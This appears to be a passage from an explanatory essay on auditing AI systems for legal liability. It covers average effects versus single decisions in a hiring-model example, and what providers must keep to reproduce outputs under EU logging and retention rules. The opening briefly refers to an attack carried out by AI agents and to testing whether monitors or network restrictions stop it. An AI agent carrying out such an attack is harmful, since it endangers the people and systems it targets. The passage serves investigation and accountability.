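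Whether the missing safeguards caused this attack is a separate question, and depends on which safeguards the state thinks OpenAI should have used. Investigators might rerun the agents with a particular network restriction or monitor in place and count how often the attack still succeeds. They could do this without knowing which features were active.

### Auditing a tendency and auditing a decision

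An audit of a model's general tendencies needs averages. Suppose an auditor gives a recruitment model 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's name. The model rejects 56% of the applications with the first name and 48% with the second. If the applications resemble those the employer receives, the difference of 8 percentage points is what the auditor set out to measure. A detailed explanation of one rejection would not provide that measurement.

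An auditor can learn little from the same figures about any one applicant with the first name. If she was rejected, the probability that she would have avoided rejection under the second name is between 0.14 and 0.93. To audit the decision about her, the auditor should run her application with the second name, repeatedly if the model samples its tokens.

Even an audit of tendencies should keep the results for each application, because a name can lead to rejection for some applicants and an interview for others while the overall rejection rates stay equal.

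A developer deciding whether to remove a component from a model needs to know its average effect on errors and ordinary performance, because the change will affect every user. An auditor who reports that the component caused the model to reject a particular application needs to test the component on that application. The auditor should state whether the claim is about the average effect or the single rejection, because the same ablation study could be cited for either.

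### What anyone has to keep

To rerun a model exactly, an investigator needs its weights, full context, sampler settings, random seed and numerical environment. For an agent, she may also need the original tool versions and a copy of the systems the agent was using. She doesn't need stored activations if she can repeat the run exactly, because the rerun will produce them again.

No rule discussed here explicitly requires anyone to keep everything needed to reproduce an output. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For certain biometric identification systems, the article lists minimum contents, including when someone used the system and which input led to a match. The article doesn't mention weights, sampler settings or seeds for any system. A provider's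 logs could therefore show what happened without letting anyone reproduce it.

A provider could also lawfully delete those logs long before the deadline for a claim. Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

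Some rules protect evidence that already exists. Once the incident rules take effect, a provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. The European Union has also given its AI Office the power to order some companies, mainly those that build a system on their own general-purpose model, to retain data and explain their systems. In US federal litigation, a party must preserve relevant electronic information once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit.

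None of these duties can recover a random seed that nobody recorded. The disclosure rules for defective products have the same limit, because they cover only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The directive's preamble treats a product as presumptively defective if it lacks legally required logging, but a missing seed would trigger this presumption only if some other rule required the seed to be recorded.

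Seeds and sampler settings take up almost no space, so providers could easily add them to their logs. Storing every version of the weights that customers have used would cost more, and full transcripts raise privacy problems. A reasonable minimum would be to record the settings for every run, keep the weights for as long as claims about them are likely, and save the full context as soon as someone reports an incident. For the context to still exist by then, the provider has to keep transcripts at least long enough for users to notice a problem.
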